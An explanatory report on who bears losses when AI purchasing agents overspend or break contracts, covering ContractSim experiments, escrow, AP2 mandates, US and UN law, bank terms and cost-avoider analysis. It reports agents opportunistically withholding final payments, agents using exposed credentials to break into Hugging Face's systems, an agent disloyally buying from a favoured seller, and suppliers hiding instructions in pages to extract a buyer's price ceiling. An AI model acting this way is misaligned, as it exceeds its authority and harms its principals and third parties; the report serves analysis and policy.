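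Sajja and Zimmermann then added one sentence at a time. In one, they told the agent to avoid breaking the contract first and to plan ahead so that it would not be forced to. In another, they told it that it might lose future contracts with the same partner if it broke this one. With such guidance, agents broke contracts in only 2.8% to 13.1% of games. General advice to plan for uncertainty had no significant effect.

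Compliance cost the agents money. With both sentences in the prompt, customers' payoffs fell towards those of a conditional complier, so most of their loss was money they would otherwise have withheld from the caterer. Suppliers earned much less than a conditional complier would, which suggests that they kept their contracts inefficiently.

Agents still often broke the contract first when the game was changed from catering to hotel cleaning, with every sum multiplied by 100, or to AI hosting, with every sum multiplied by 1,000.

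The agents were much better at protecting themselves. When the partner was an exploiter, they broke the contract in return in at least 89.5% of the games where they had the chance. Some were slow to stop honoring it, though. As a supplier, Claude Opus 5 lost an average of $19.60 on ingredients for a customer that never paid.

### When future business is enough

Two companies that expect to trade again have a reason to keep their contracts. Sajja and Zimmermann calculate how strong that reason has to be. Let R be what a party earns from an order when both sides comply, T what it earns by breaking the contract while the other side complies, and P what it earns once both have stopped complying. Let δ be the weight it gives to the next order compared with the current one. If the other side responds to a breach by never complying again, keeping the contract is worth R/(1 − δ) and breaking it is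 worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Suppose the buying company gains $3,000 from an order if it pays in full, $5,000 if it withholds a final instalment of $2,000, and nothing from later orders if the supplier refuses to deal with it. Then δ has to be at least 2,000/5,000, or 0.4. If the company values future money as much as present money, there must be at least a 40% chance after each order that there will be another. The result assumes that the supplier learns of every breach. The supplier has no such protection in a one-off purchase, or when the buyer can come back under another name.

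Even in a single deal, an agent can gain by committing to keep its word. Sajja and Zimmermann consider an agent that chooses a plan before signing and sticks to it even if a breach later becomes profitable. If the other side can foresee the plan, it will not sign with an agent that intends to break the contract, so the honest plan earns more. The other side might predict the plan from the agent's record or by running a copy of the same model.

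The researchers acknowledge that this argument is weakest for breaches like the one GPT-5.6 Sol usually committed. After the last delivery, the supplier has nothing left to withhold in return. Anticipating the breach doesn't help much either if the breach is small. A supplier that expects $3,000 profit from an order still makes $1,000 if the buyer keeps the last $2,000, so it would rather sign than lose the order, even if it knows the buyer won't pay in full.

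Rearranging the schedule of payments and deliveries does not remove the problem, because one side always acts last. If the last payment follows the last delivery, a buyer that considers only this contract has no reason to pay. If the payment comes first, the supplier likewise has no reason to bear the cost of delivering. In either case, the other side has to rely on something outside the schedule.

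### Who can enforce each term

The terms of a deal differ in who can enforce them before any harm occurs. These are examples from the purchasing agent's dealings:

| Term | Who can enforce it in advance | How | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer spends at most $10,000 a day with the supplier | The buyer's own gate | It blocks the excess payment | The buyer can change the rule at any time |
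| The buyer pays for each delivery before the next | The supplier | It stops delivering | Nothing protects the payment for the last delivery |
| The buyer pays the final $2,000 after delivery | A third party that already holds the money | It releases the money on proof of delivery | The two sides may disagree about the proof |
| The buyer keeps the supplier's drawings confidential | Nobody | The supplier can only seek a remedy afterwards | The secret is already out |

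The buyer's gate is of little use to the supplier for the last three terms, because it can block payments but not make them. A judge inside the buyer's system might stop some messages that reveal the drawings, but the buyer decides whether to run it.

### The arithmetic of withholding $2,000

Suppose withholding the instalment saves the buyer G. With probability q, the supplier notices the breach, pursues it and proves it. The buyer then loses F in total, including any part of the instalment that it has to pay after all. On average, withholding pays if

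G > q × F.

With G at $2,000 and q at 80%, F has to exceed $2,500 to make withholding unprofitable. If the only consequence is that the buyer must then pay the $2,000, it still gains an average of 2,000 − 0.8 × 2,000 = $400 by withholding. If q is 50%, F has to exceed $4,000.

A supplier will notice a missing payment at once, so q depends mainly on whether it pursues the claim. A $2,000 claim may not be worth pursuing, especially if the buyer is abroad, and purchasing agents are likely to handle many orders this small.

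The penalty also has to count toward the agent's goal. A company may care about a fine that arrives six months later, but an agent judged only on the money left after this order has no reason to consider it. ContractSim's agents changed their behaviour after a single sentence about lost business. A company that wants its agent to respond to a penalty should therefore put the penalty in the prompt, or tell the agent to pay what the company owes.

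### Staged payments, bonds and escrow

Staged payments reduce G. If the final instalment is $500 instead of $2,000, the penalty only has to exceed $625 at the same 80%. But the buyer then has to pay the other $1,500 earlier, so it loses more if the supplier stops work. Claude Opus 5's breach as a caterer shows that the supplier also needs a reason to continue at every stage, so the remaining payments should always exceed the cost of the remaining work. ContractSim's contracts already spread the money over six payments, and the buyer still had a reason to withhold the last one.

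A bond secures F. The buyer deposits a sum with a third party, which pays it to the supplier if the supplier proves a breach. This solves the common problem of a party that owes a penalty but can't pay or can't be found. A bond doesn't change q, so if q is 80%, the bond must still exceed $2,500 to secure a $2,000 payment. Bonds are more useful for promises that nobody can carry out in advance, such as keeping drawings confidential or delivering on time. The parties then have to agree on what a breach would cost, which is hard when the promise is to keep a secret.

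With escrow, the buyer no longer has a choice to make after delivery:

1. The buyer deposits the $2,000 with a third party before the supplier starts work.
2. The supplier checks that the money is there, then makes and delivers the goods.
3. The third party receives proof of delivery and releases the $2,000 to the supplier.

After the second step, the buyer's agent has no payment left to withhold, so G is zero. This result does not depend on the agent's prompt, its training or its view of future business. The agent can still refuse to make the deposit, but the supplier will not have spent anything on the order by then. Escrow also ties up less money than the bond, $2,000 instead of more than $2,500.

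This works only if the buyer can't control the proof. If the release requires the buyer's confirmation, the agent can withhold that instead, and will again be tempted to if refusing might get the money back. If a courier's record is enough, a supplier can send a box of scrap and still be paid. A reasonable compromise is to release the money automatically seven days after the courier's record unless the buyer shows that the goods are faulty. A buyer considering a false complaint then faces the same calculation as before, with q as the chance of being exposed and F as what it loses if exposed.

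Escrow therefore works better when an outsider can easily check the goods. Anyone can compare a part number with an order, and a program can run an agreed set of tests on software. It is much harder to judge whether a consultant's report is any good, so escrow helps less when buying services. Both sides also have to trust the third party not to lose the money or favour one of them.

### What a signed mandate proves

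Another approach is to improve the evidence. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for payments by agents, in September 2025, according to Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*, a vendor's guide. AP2 uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what someone has authorised. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, describes a Checkout Mandate for what the agent is buying and a linked Payment Mandate for the payment, each with its own receipt.

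The signer creates a digital signature from the exact text of the record and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the text. If somebody changes $2,000 to $3,000 afterward, the check fails.

A person can sign for one particular purchase. Alternatively, Eco explains, the person can sign an open mandate that authorises a key held by the agent, and the agent then signs purchases by itself. The purchasing agent's mandate might allow orders for machine parts up to $10,000.

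A valid mandate proves that someone with the right key approved these terms and that nobody has altered them since. A supplier can therefore check the agent's authority for itself, whereas it has to take the buyer's word for what the gate allows. The buyer still needs the gate to enforce a daily cap, because the cap also depends on the day's other payments.

*Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open and secure standard for agentic payments*, a post on Google's developer forum, presents mandates as protection against purchases that an agent makes in error, and they do prevent some, such as an order above the signed limit. But an agent that orders $9,900 worth of the wrong part stays within an open mandate for parts up to $10,000. So does an agent that acts on a hostile email, if its order fits the terms. AP2 describes the signature as proof of the user's intent, but it proves intent only as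 far as the signed text captures what the user wanted.

A mandate also does not prove who is using the key. Eco notes that AP2 does not itself attest the agent's identity, a task it assigns to a separate Visa protocol. If a thief copies the agent's key, the thief's orders will carry valid signatures until someone cancels the key.

A mandate also does not show that the goods arrived, that they work or that the buyer will have money when the instalment is due. AP2's stated role is to provide supporting evidence that helps payment networks establish accountability and liability, which does not settle the legal effect of that evidence.

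Mandates and receipts raise q in the calculation above. If q rises from 50% to 80%, the penalty needed to secure the $2,000 falls from $4,000 to $2,500. But even with perfect proof, the penalty has to exceed $2,000. In ContractSim, both sides could see the contract, every payment and every delivery, so the caterer always had evidence. Customers still withheld the last payment, because the caterer could do nothing with the evidence after its last delivery.

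## Who bears the loss today when an agent exceeds its authority or breaks a contract?

Under current US law and the United Nations' model rules, the company whose agent placed an order bears most losses at first, whether the agent overspent, bought the wrong thing or failed to pay. A real supplier, unlike the caterer in ContractSim, can take its evidence to court, and it will usually sue that company. The company can try to recover the money from the firm that provided the agent, but that firm's terms may exclude the claim.

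### Tracing an order to a company

Software is not a legal person. It can't own money, pay damages or appear in court, so somebody else has to answer for what it does. In law, linking an AI agent's action to a person or company is called attribution.

American lawyers describe that link in two ways. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). On this view, the purchasing agent's order is the buyer's order. According to another law firm's guide, republished by Mondaq, courts will probably borrow the rules for human agents and ask whether the company authorised what the software did. Both approaches rule out the defence that the AI acted on its own behalf, but they can lead to different results when an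 agent exceeds a limit.

Suppose no gate is in place and the purchasing agent orders $15,000 of custom parts from one supplier in a day, which breaks the $10,000 cap (R1). The buyer doesn't need the parts, and they would resell for only $9,000, so someone loses $6,000. If a court applies the rules for human agents, who bears the loss depends on what the buyer and the supplier knew and did.

Actual authority covers what the principal has told the agent it may do, expressly or by implication. The cap means the buyer never expressly authorised this order. But if the agent had exceeded the cap several times before and the buyer had paid each invoice without comment, a court could find that the buyer had implicitly authorised larger orders.

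Apparent authority protects a supplier that reasonably believes the agent may act, as long as the belief comes from something the principal, here the buyer, said or did. For example, the buyer might have registered the agent on the supplier's website, given it a company email address or paid for its earlier orders. In that case, a supplier that has never heard of R1 can probably hold the buyer to the $15,000 order. An email from the agent saying it may spend up to $20,000 is not enough by itself, because the statement did not come from the buyer. Language models sometimes make such claims without any basis, so a supplier that relies only on the agent's claim is taking a risk.

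A principal ratifies an unauthorised act by accepting its benefits after learning of the act. If the buyer discovers the order and installs the parts anyway, it has to pay for them. A buyer that wants to dispute the order should refuse the delivery and tell the supplier promptly.

If the buyer neither authorised the order in any of these ways nor ratified it, the supplier keeps the parts and bears the $6,000 loss. A supplier misled by a human agent can often claim against that person, because a person who acts for someone else normally warrants that they have the authority to do so. The supplier cannot bring such a claim against software. It is therefore better off if the court treats the program as the buyer's instrument, because the buyer then cannot argue that a separate agent lacked authority.

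### What courts have decided so far

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), one of the two best-known rulings, Air Canada's chatbot had told a customer they could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and held the airline liable, reasoning that a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether it comes from a chatbot or an ordinary page. Neither of the two rulings concerns an agent that broke a private spending limit.

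The case is good evidence that a company can't disclaim responsibility for its software, but the customer's claim was about false information, not an order that exceeded a limit. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts. Dickinson Wright nevertheless expects US courts to reach the same result.

The defendant in *Mobley v. Workday* sells software that screens job applications for employers. A federal court in California allowed discrimination claims against Workday to proceed on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. The "agent" in this theory is the company, which can pay damages, rather than its software. The court has not yet decided whether Workday is liable, and the claims rest on discrimination law, so the ruling does not establish that a supplier could sue the maker of a purchasing agent over a bad order. It does suggest that a vendor may be sued as well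 as its customer.

### Statutes on automated contracts

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a binding contract even if nobody on either side knew what they were agreeing to. The Act calls a program that acts without a person's review an "electronic agent". It also lets individuals undo certain mistakes they make while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave them no chance to correct the mistake. It has no similar rule for mistakes made by a person's own agent, so a buyer has to rely on general contract law for those.

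The UN's trade law commission adopted a more detailed text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, in July 2024. The published version includes a guide that explains the rules article by article (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law is a template with no legal force until a country enacts it.

Under Article 7, the procedure the parties have agreed on determines who an automated system's action is attributed to. That procedure may be in their contract or in the rules of a platform they both use. If they have not agreed on one, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to take such actions. The guide lists factors for identifying this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. For the purchasing agent, all of these point to the buyer, even if a software firm runs the agent as a service. An unexpected outcome is not by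 itself a reason to deny attribution.

Attribution does not settle who has to pay. The guide's starting point is that a business bears the risk of what its automated system does, and the optional Article 8 provides an exception for unexpected actions. The other party can't rely on an action if two conditions hold:

- The party that used the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that it was unexpected.

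The $15,000 order would probably fail the second condition, because it might not look odd to a supplier that doesn't know the cap. But if a buyer that normally orders 20 pumps a month orders 20,000, the supplier ought to ask before shipping. The article also covers interference by third parties and programming errors. A supplier that sent the agent hidden instructions to place a huge order would find it very hard to argue that it thought the buyer wanted the goods.

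Article 8 becomes difficult to apply when the supplier uses an agent too. If the buyer's agent mentions its $10,000 limit in a message that only the supplier's agent reads, it is unclear whether the supplier knows about the limit. The drafters considered adding a rule on how to establish what a party knows when software acts for it. One suggestion was to look at how the party had designed the system and the circumstances in which it used the system. The drafters left the question to judges, so the answer could differ from country to country.

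Companies can avoid some of this uncertainty by agreeing on rules in advance, because Article 8 applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains standard clauses for this purpose. The May 2026 version was a working draft that the European Law Institute had not yet approved.

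### Getting the money back from the bank

A buyer that has already paid may also have a dispute with its bank. Winning one dispute does not settle the other. The buyer might owe the supplier nothing and still have no right to a refund from the bank. A legal alert on agents' payments, also on Mondaq, sets out the main US rules:

| Payment | Rule | Effect when an agent oversteps |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer's bank transfer or debit card | Regulation E | The payment counts as authorised if the customer gave the agent the login details, until the customer tells the bank that the agent's authority has ended |
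| Consumer's credit card | Regulation Z | The payment counts as authorised if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority, but the customer can dispute goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed |
| Company's payment order, and wire transfers generally | Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code | The payment generally binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith |

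Article 4A applies to the purchasing agent's company when it pays by bank transfer. The agent has the correct credentials, so a $15,000 payment passes the security procedure just as a $1,500 payment would. Such procedures are designed to verify who sent the instruction. Citi (2026) states in its online user agreement that its procedures are not meant to detect errors in what the customer asks for.

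Consumers can dispute a purchase more easily if they pay by credit card. If an agent orders shoes in the wrong size, it may have had apparent authority to buy them, but the customer can refuse the shoes and contest the charge. The merchant then usually bears the loss, even if it shipped exactly what the agent ordered. According to the alert, people who merely dislike what their agent chose have an incentive to describe the problem as a failed delivery. Large merchants can require the platform behind the agent to cover such losses, but small merchants rarely have enough bargaining power.

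### Banks put agents' errors on their customers

In October and November 2026, several large US banks rewrote their terms for customers who give outside agents access to their accounts. Under Citi's unusually explicit new section, if a customer gives an agent their credentials, Citi will treat everything the agent does as authorised, even actions that conflict with the customer's instructions. The customer is responsible when the agent misinterprets an instruction, does something unintended or exceeds its authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law." The section does not apply to AI tools that Citi provides.

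Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) announces similar terms from 24 November, under which the bank may treat requests made through an outside AI tool as the customer's own. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) adds that, under the full terms, customers use agents at their own risk and the bank disclaims any duty to monitor them. According to the same article, JPMorgan Chase is introducing a comparable rule on 1 January 2027, although it does not allow outside agents to log in at all.

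The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already made customers responsible for people they had appointed to use their accounts. It counted those people's transactions as authorised, "including those you did not want or intend". The banks now apply much the same rule to software, which can make far more payments than a person could before anyone notices a problem.

Wells Fargo also requires customers to revoke an agent's authority in time, keep evidence that they did so and show it to the bank on request, according to Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish news report that draws on American Banker and Wired. Customers remain responsible until the bank has received notice. This matters for R2, the ban on orders after approval is withdrawn, because a company that withdraws approval at noon but tells the bank at five bears the risk of any payment the agent makes in between.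 Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if the customer has done everything right and the agent carries on anyway.

A bank can't use its terms to remove rights that the law guarantees to consumers. Citi's agreement also counts a payment as authorised if someone else obtains the credentials from the agent and uses them. But Regulation E treats a payment as authorised because the consumer chose to give somebody access, and a consumer whose agent leaked a password did not choose to give it to the thief. The consumer could reasonably contest the charge on that ground, although the bank may argue that the consumer caused the loss by giving the agent the password. Companies have weaker protection, because Article 4A leaves more of the risk to be allocated by the agreement between the bank and its customer.

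### Card networks and American Express

Card networks have so far concentrated on proving what the customer authorised. According to the payments alert, Visa and Mastercard have both issued rules or guidance on purchases by agents. Visa requires platforms that let agents pay to register with the network, verify the user's instructions, apply controls that match the user's limits and record each transaction. Platforms that comply are likely to avoid fines from the network, but their customers can still sue them for exceeding an instruction.

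American Express promises in *The next generation of commerce* that its Agent Purchase Protection will cover charges that result when a registered agent departs from what the cardholder approved. Kiplinger wrote in November 2026 that American Express was the only card provider offering such protection, but the company's own page describes it as a future service, so a cardholder would need to check that it has started before relying on it.

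The conditions limit the protection to verifiable errors. The agent has to send American Express a record of the purchase the cardholder approved, and the cardholder first has to try to return the goods where possible. Claims may fail if the instruction was subjective, such as a request for the "best" product. A cardholder who approved a particular pump can easily show that the agent bought a different one, but American Express may refuse to pay if the cardholder asked for a good pump at a fair price and the agent chose badly.

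Many disputes will probably be of this second kind. An article on loss allocation, republished by Mondaq, calls such purchases "misauthorized". The customer delegated something, the agent was genuine and the merchant had good reason to trust the order, but the customer never wanted this result. The payments alert gives the example of an agent that books a flight meeting every stated requirement but leaving the passenger only an hour between flights to clear customs and recheck their bags. The passenger can argue that the ticket obviously had to be usable, and the platform can reply that the passenger never stated that requirement.

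### When the agent doesn't pay

The rules on authority matter less once a valid contract exists. If the agent breaks R4 by withholding the final $2,000 after delivery, the buyer still owes the money. Liability for breach of contract generally depends on whether a party performed, not on whether it was at fault. Similarly, under Article 10 of the Model Law, using an automated system does not by itself excuse a party from the legal consequences of breaking a rule of law.

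The supplier has the better legal case, but until it collects, it bears the loss and still has to pay its own staff and lenders. Suing the model's developer instead is rarely an option, because the supplier has no contract with the developer and negligence law gives it little protection against purely financial losses.

If the agent reveals the buyer's ceiling price (R3), the buyer bears the whole loss. Suppose the buyer would have paid $45,000 but pays $50,000 because the supplier learned the ceiling. The contract is valid, and the supplier did nothing wrong by reading an email addressed to it. If the supplier tricked the agent into revealing the ceiling, the buyer might have a claim, but would have to prove both the trick and the price it would otherwise have paid.

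### Recovering the loss from the provider

The buyer's remaining option is a claim against the firm that provided the agent or the model. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest builders of AI agents has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The buyer in the $15,000 example owes the supplier the full price and, under such terms, has little chance of recovering its $6,000 from the provider.

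According to the guide to agency law, buyers can negotiate for the vendor to indemnify them, meaning reimburse them, for harm from an agent's unauthorised actions. Vendors may in turn require the buyer to keep a person involved in decisions. That condition could defeat a claim by a company that let its agent order parts unattended, even if the error was in the vendor's software.

If the contract doesn't cover the error, it is hard to predict who will bear the loss. The payments alert describes the relationship between customers and banks as fairly clear, but not the one between users and the platforms that run their agents. Courts will have to examine what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. A breach of a setting such as "spend at most $10,000 a day" should be easier to prove than a poor choice that no setting covered.

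A "solely responsible" clause binds only the provider and its customer, not a supplier, consumer or regulator who never agreed to it. Someone the agent has harmed can still sue the provider if another area of law allows the claim. A court may also look critically at a disclaimer by a firm that in practice designed and controlled the agent.

### Harm to people outside the deal

Suppose the purchasing agent finds a rival supplier's password online and uses it to copy a private price list. The rival has no contract with the buyer or the model's developer, so contract terms can't decide who owes it compensation. OpenAI's agents did something similar on a much larger scale when they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems in 2026. According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI has since notified dozens of third parties about its agents' activities, which included using exposed credentials. A nonprofit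 and Florida's attorney general have each sued the company.

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires someone to have accessed a computer intentionally or knowingly. That is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. A victim can instead claim negligence. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports from a discussion in Washington that such a claim requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions and a recognised injury caused by that failure. The victim can also argue that the agent is a defective product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims over an AI chatbot to proceed.

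California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company is not automatically liable, and can still argue, for instance, that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that someone else was partly at fault.

Congress is considering a stricter rule for hacking. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright was still discussing what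 would happen "if it passes". The bill would not help a supplier with an unpaid invoice or a buyer with unwanted parts. It is separate from Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) dates to July and whose full title concerns access and nondiscriminatory transfer.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. A person can claim compensation for a defective product without proving that its maker was careless. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property or loss of data, not for purely financial losses. Someone whose private files are destroyed by an agent may therefore have a claim, but a company has none under the directive if an agent spends $15,000 of its money on the wrong parts.

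Britain and Singapore have so far mainly produced guidance. In January 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published a draft statement on liability for AI harms. It starts from the position that AI has no legal personality and applies existing rules such as negligence to the people and companies involved. That month, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued a voluntary framework for AI agents. It recommends limits on what agents can access and keeps people accountable for them. Neither document determines who pays in a particular dispute, although a court might use such guidance to judge what a careful company would have done.

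### Whether a gate, a log or a test certificate changes the result

A gate that works prevents the $15,000 order, so there is no loss to allocate. If it fails, having a gate does little for the buyer's legal position, because apparent authority depends on what the supplier could reasonably believe, and the supplier can't see the gate. The buyer would do better to tell the supplier about the limit. Their contract could say that orders above $10,000 a day bind the buyer only if a named manager confirms them, or a signed mandate could state the limit. A supplier that has been told the limit and ships $15,000 of parts anyway can hardly claim it believed the agent had authority.

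The buyer can do something similar with its bank. Under Article 4A, a bank that wants to hold a customer to an unauthorised payment must also show that it followed any written customer instruction restricting which payments to accept. This applies only if the instruction doesn't conflict with their agreement and the bank had a reasonable opportunity to act on it. If the bank has accepted a daily cap for each supplier and lets a payment exceed it, the buyer has a much stronger claim to a refund than if the buyer had enforced the cap only in its own software.

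If an outsider brings a claim, courts will probably ask whether the company took reasonable care in choosing, testing and monitoring its agent, and a gate on dangerous actions is evidence that it did. The lack of a gate could support an argument that the product was defective, especially if a safer design was feasible. How much protection courts will expect is unsettled, but they will probably expect more as gates become more common.

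Logs have a more immediate effect, because they often determine who can prove their case. According to the article on loss allocation, the customer, merchant, payment firm and platform may each hold only part of the record. Under Citi's agreement, the bank's own records are conclusive unless there is substantial evidence to the contrary. A buyer that wants to show it withdrew approval at noon therefore needs a reliable record of the time and of the notice it sent.

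The same log can also be used against the company that keeps it. If it shows that a manager received an alert about the $15,000 order and let the delivery go ahead, the supplier can argue that the company ratified the order. Deleting the log would not solve the problem, because under the EU directive a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to do so.

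A test certificate has the least certain effect. It may help a company show that it took care, if the test covered the kind of task that went wrong and the agent has not changed since. It does not cancel the supplier's right to payment, and none of the statutes or terms described here gives a company immunity for passing a test. A vendor's certificate is more useful to the buyer if the vendor also promises in the contract that the agent will meet the certified violation rate. Even then, one bad order would not prove a breach, because a rate of one violation in 1,000 orders allows some violations.

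A certificate could even weaken the buyer's position under Article 8. To escape an unexpected order, the buyer must show that it could not reasonably have expected the agent's action, and according to the guide, information about how the system works may be relevant. If the buyer's own tests showed that the agent exceeds its cap once in 1,000 orders, the supplier can argue that the buyer knew the agent would eventually do so. The buyer could reply that it expected an occasional small excess but not an order for 20,000 pumps. The Model Law does not specify whether a party has to foresee the type of error or the particular order, so a court would have to decide.

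## Who should have the duty to prevent the harm?

For the spending cap (R1), the party that pays for a bad order is usually the one that could most easily have prevented it, because under current law the buyer pays first, and the buyer can install a gate. But a duty on the buyer alone works badly when a gate would cost a small company more than it saves, or when hundreds of agents cause harm together while each stays within its limits.

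### What each party can see, stop and afford

A duty does little good if its holder can't foresee the violation, can't stop it or can't pay for the precaution. The table compares the parties that could hold the duty when the purchasing agent places an order.

| Party | Can see | Can stop | Can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The messages and tool results it receives | Its own next action | Nothing, because it owns nothing |
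| Developer | The model's behaviour in tests | Some bad tendencies, through training | A lot, spread over many customers |
| Deployer | The buyer's limits, ledger and logs | Any tool call that passes through its gate | Depends on its size |
| Supplier | The order and any signed mandate | Shipment | A check on larger orders |
| Platform | Both accounts, and many deals at once | Payment or access | A small cost on every deal |

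The developer has the money but can't tell whether a $9,000 order breaks a spending cap it has never seen. It is better placed to meet general requirements before release. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Law-Following AI* that developers are few and can absorb the cost of such requirements more easily than ordinary users.

Sometimes only the deployer can prevent the harm, because the deployer causes it. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because the firm behind the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, but the user may never learn that the cheaper offer existed.

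### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of harm and its prevention. One way to do this is to put the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take exactly those precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent, so no official has to prescribe them.

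Suppose that without precautions, one deal in 500 leads to a $50,000 order over the cap, and the whole sum is lost. The expected loss is $50,000/500 = $100 a deal. If a precaution costs c dollars a deal and stops a share e of these orders, the total cost per deal is

c + (1 − e) × 100.

The buyer's gate costs $1 a deal and stops all such orders. The supplier can instead check a signed mandate that states the buyer's limit, but this check costs $8 a deal and stops 90% of them.

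| Precaution | Cost per deal | Remaining expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Supplier's check | $8 | $10 | $18 |
| Buyer's gate | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| Both | $9 | $0 | $9 |

The buyer is the cheapest cost avoider here. If the law put the loss on the supplier, the supplier would pay for the check and accept the remaining $10, which wastes $17 a deal compared with the gate. The supplier could instead offer the buyer a $2 discount to install a gate, which would leave both better off. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining were free, the parties would find the cheapest solution wherever the law put the loss. But paying a lawyer to negotiate would quickly use up the $17 saving, and the supplier can't see whether the gate is running. The legal rule therefore matters most for small deals between strangers, which companies are most likely to leave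 to agents.

The answer depends on the facts. Suppose a small buyer makes ten deals a year and a gate costs it $2,000 a year, or $200 a deal, which is more than the loss the gate prevents. The supplier can still check the mandate for $8, so it is better placed to prevent the harm, at a total cost of $18.

A platform may be able to prevent the harm at a lower total cost than either. Suppose some suppliers trade under several account names, so the buyer's gate stops only 90% of the over-cap orders and its total cost rises to $11. A platform that has verified who owns each account might check the cap for 50 cents a deal and stop 98% of those orders, for a total cost of $2.50.

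There may also be no single best party to bear the duty. Suppose the gate stops 80% of the orders and the supplier's check catches 90% of those that get past it. The gate alone then costs $21 in total, the check alone $18, and the two together $11, so an efficient rule has to give both parties a reason to act.

### An allocation for agents that use their owners' accounts

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) applies a similar principle to agents that operate inside a person's account on a platform. If the platform decides whether such an agent may act, it can shut out useful agents after others have invested in them. If the account holder decides, the agent's provider has too little reason to prevent harm to everyone else. Zhang and Xu favour "certified delegation", in which a platform may not refuse an agent that meets a verifiable safety standard merely because it is automated.

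Their rule for liability is that responsibility should fall on the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. They propose this division:

| Party | Main responsibilities |
|---|---|
| Agent provider | Actions beyond the agent's authority, unsafe automation, privacy breaches, missing logs, ignoring a withdrawal of authority |
| Platform | Arbitrary exclusion of certified agents, careless authentication, refusals without logged reasons |
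| Account holder | Knowingly authorising a malicious agent, fraudulent instructions, overriding required warnings |
| Certifier | Grossly negligent or corrupt review, failure to update standards after known risks |

Their economic model does not yield a unique liability rule, as they acknowledge, so the division does not follow from it. The division also leaves out the cost of each precaution, which is central to Calabresi's test, and has no row for the counterparty.

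For R1, it sensibly makes the provider responsible, because an order over the cap exceeds the agent's authority. A provider with thousands of customers can build one gate and let each customer set the cap, which is probably cheaper than having every buyer build its own. Holding the provider responsible is nearly the opposite of the commercial terms that make the customer solely responsible for an agent's mistakes. A buyer that built its own agent is also the provider and has nobody to pass the loss to.

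R3, the rule against revealing the ceiling price, is a harder case. The agent is authorized to send emails, so only the content of the message is wrong. The leak might count as a privacy breach, for which the provider is responsible. But if the supplier hid instructions in a product page to extract the price, the supplier could have prevented the leak with no effort or expense by leaving them out. The missing row therefore matters most for R3.

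R3 also shows a limit of the cost-avoider test. If a leaked ceiling costs the buyer $5,000, the supplier gains the same $5,000, and no goods are wasted and nobody is hurt. The social cost is mainly what buyers then spend to protect their secrets and the deals they avoid for fear of leaks. That is a reason to forbid trickery, but a weak reason to make developers or platforms insure every buyer's bargaining position.

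The proposed division gives no clear answer for R4, the promise to pay after delivery. An agent that withholds the final $2,000 may be acting within its authority and without any fraudulent instruction from the account holder. Contract law settles the question, because the buyer owes the money either way. The buyer is also the cheapest cost avoider, since it can schedule the payment for almost nothing.

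Zhang and Xu suggest that insurance, bonds and escrow could support their rules, and that providers of high-risk agents might have to insure themselves or post a bond before certification.

### Duties for the agent itself

All these proposals put duties on people and companies. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law should also put duties on the agent. They call an entity a "legal actor" if it can act and can breach legal duties, whether or not it has any rights. They write that people do not blame a knife for a stabbing, but that a knife that could recognise an attempted murder and pull back its blade could reasonably be required to do so.

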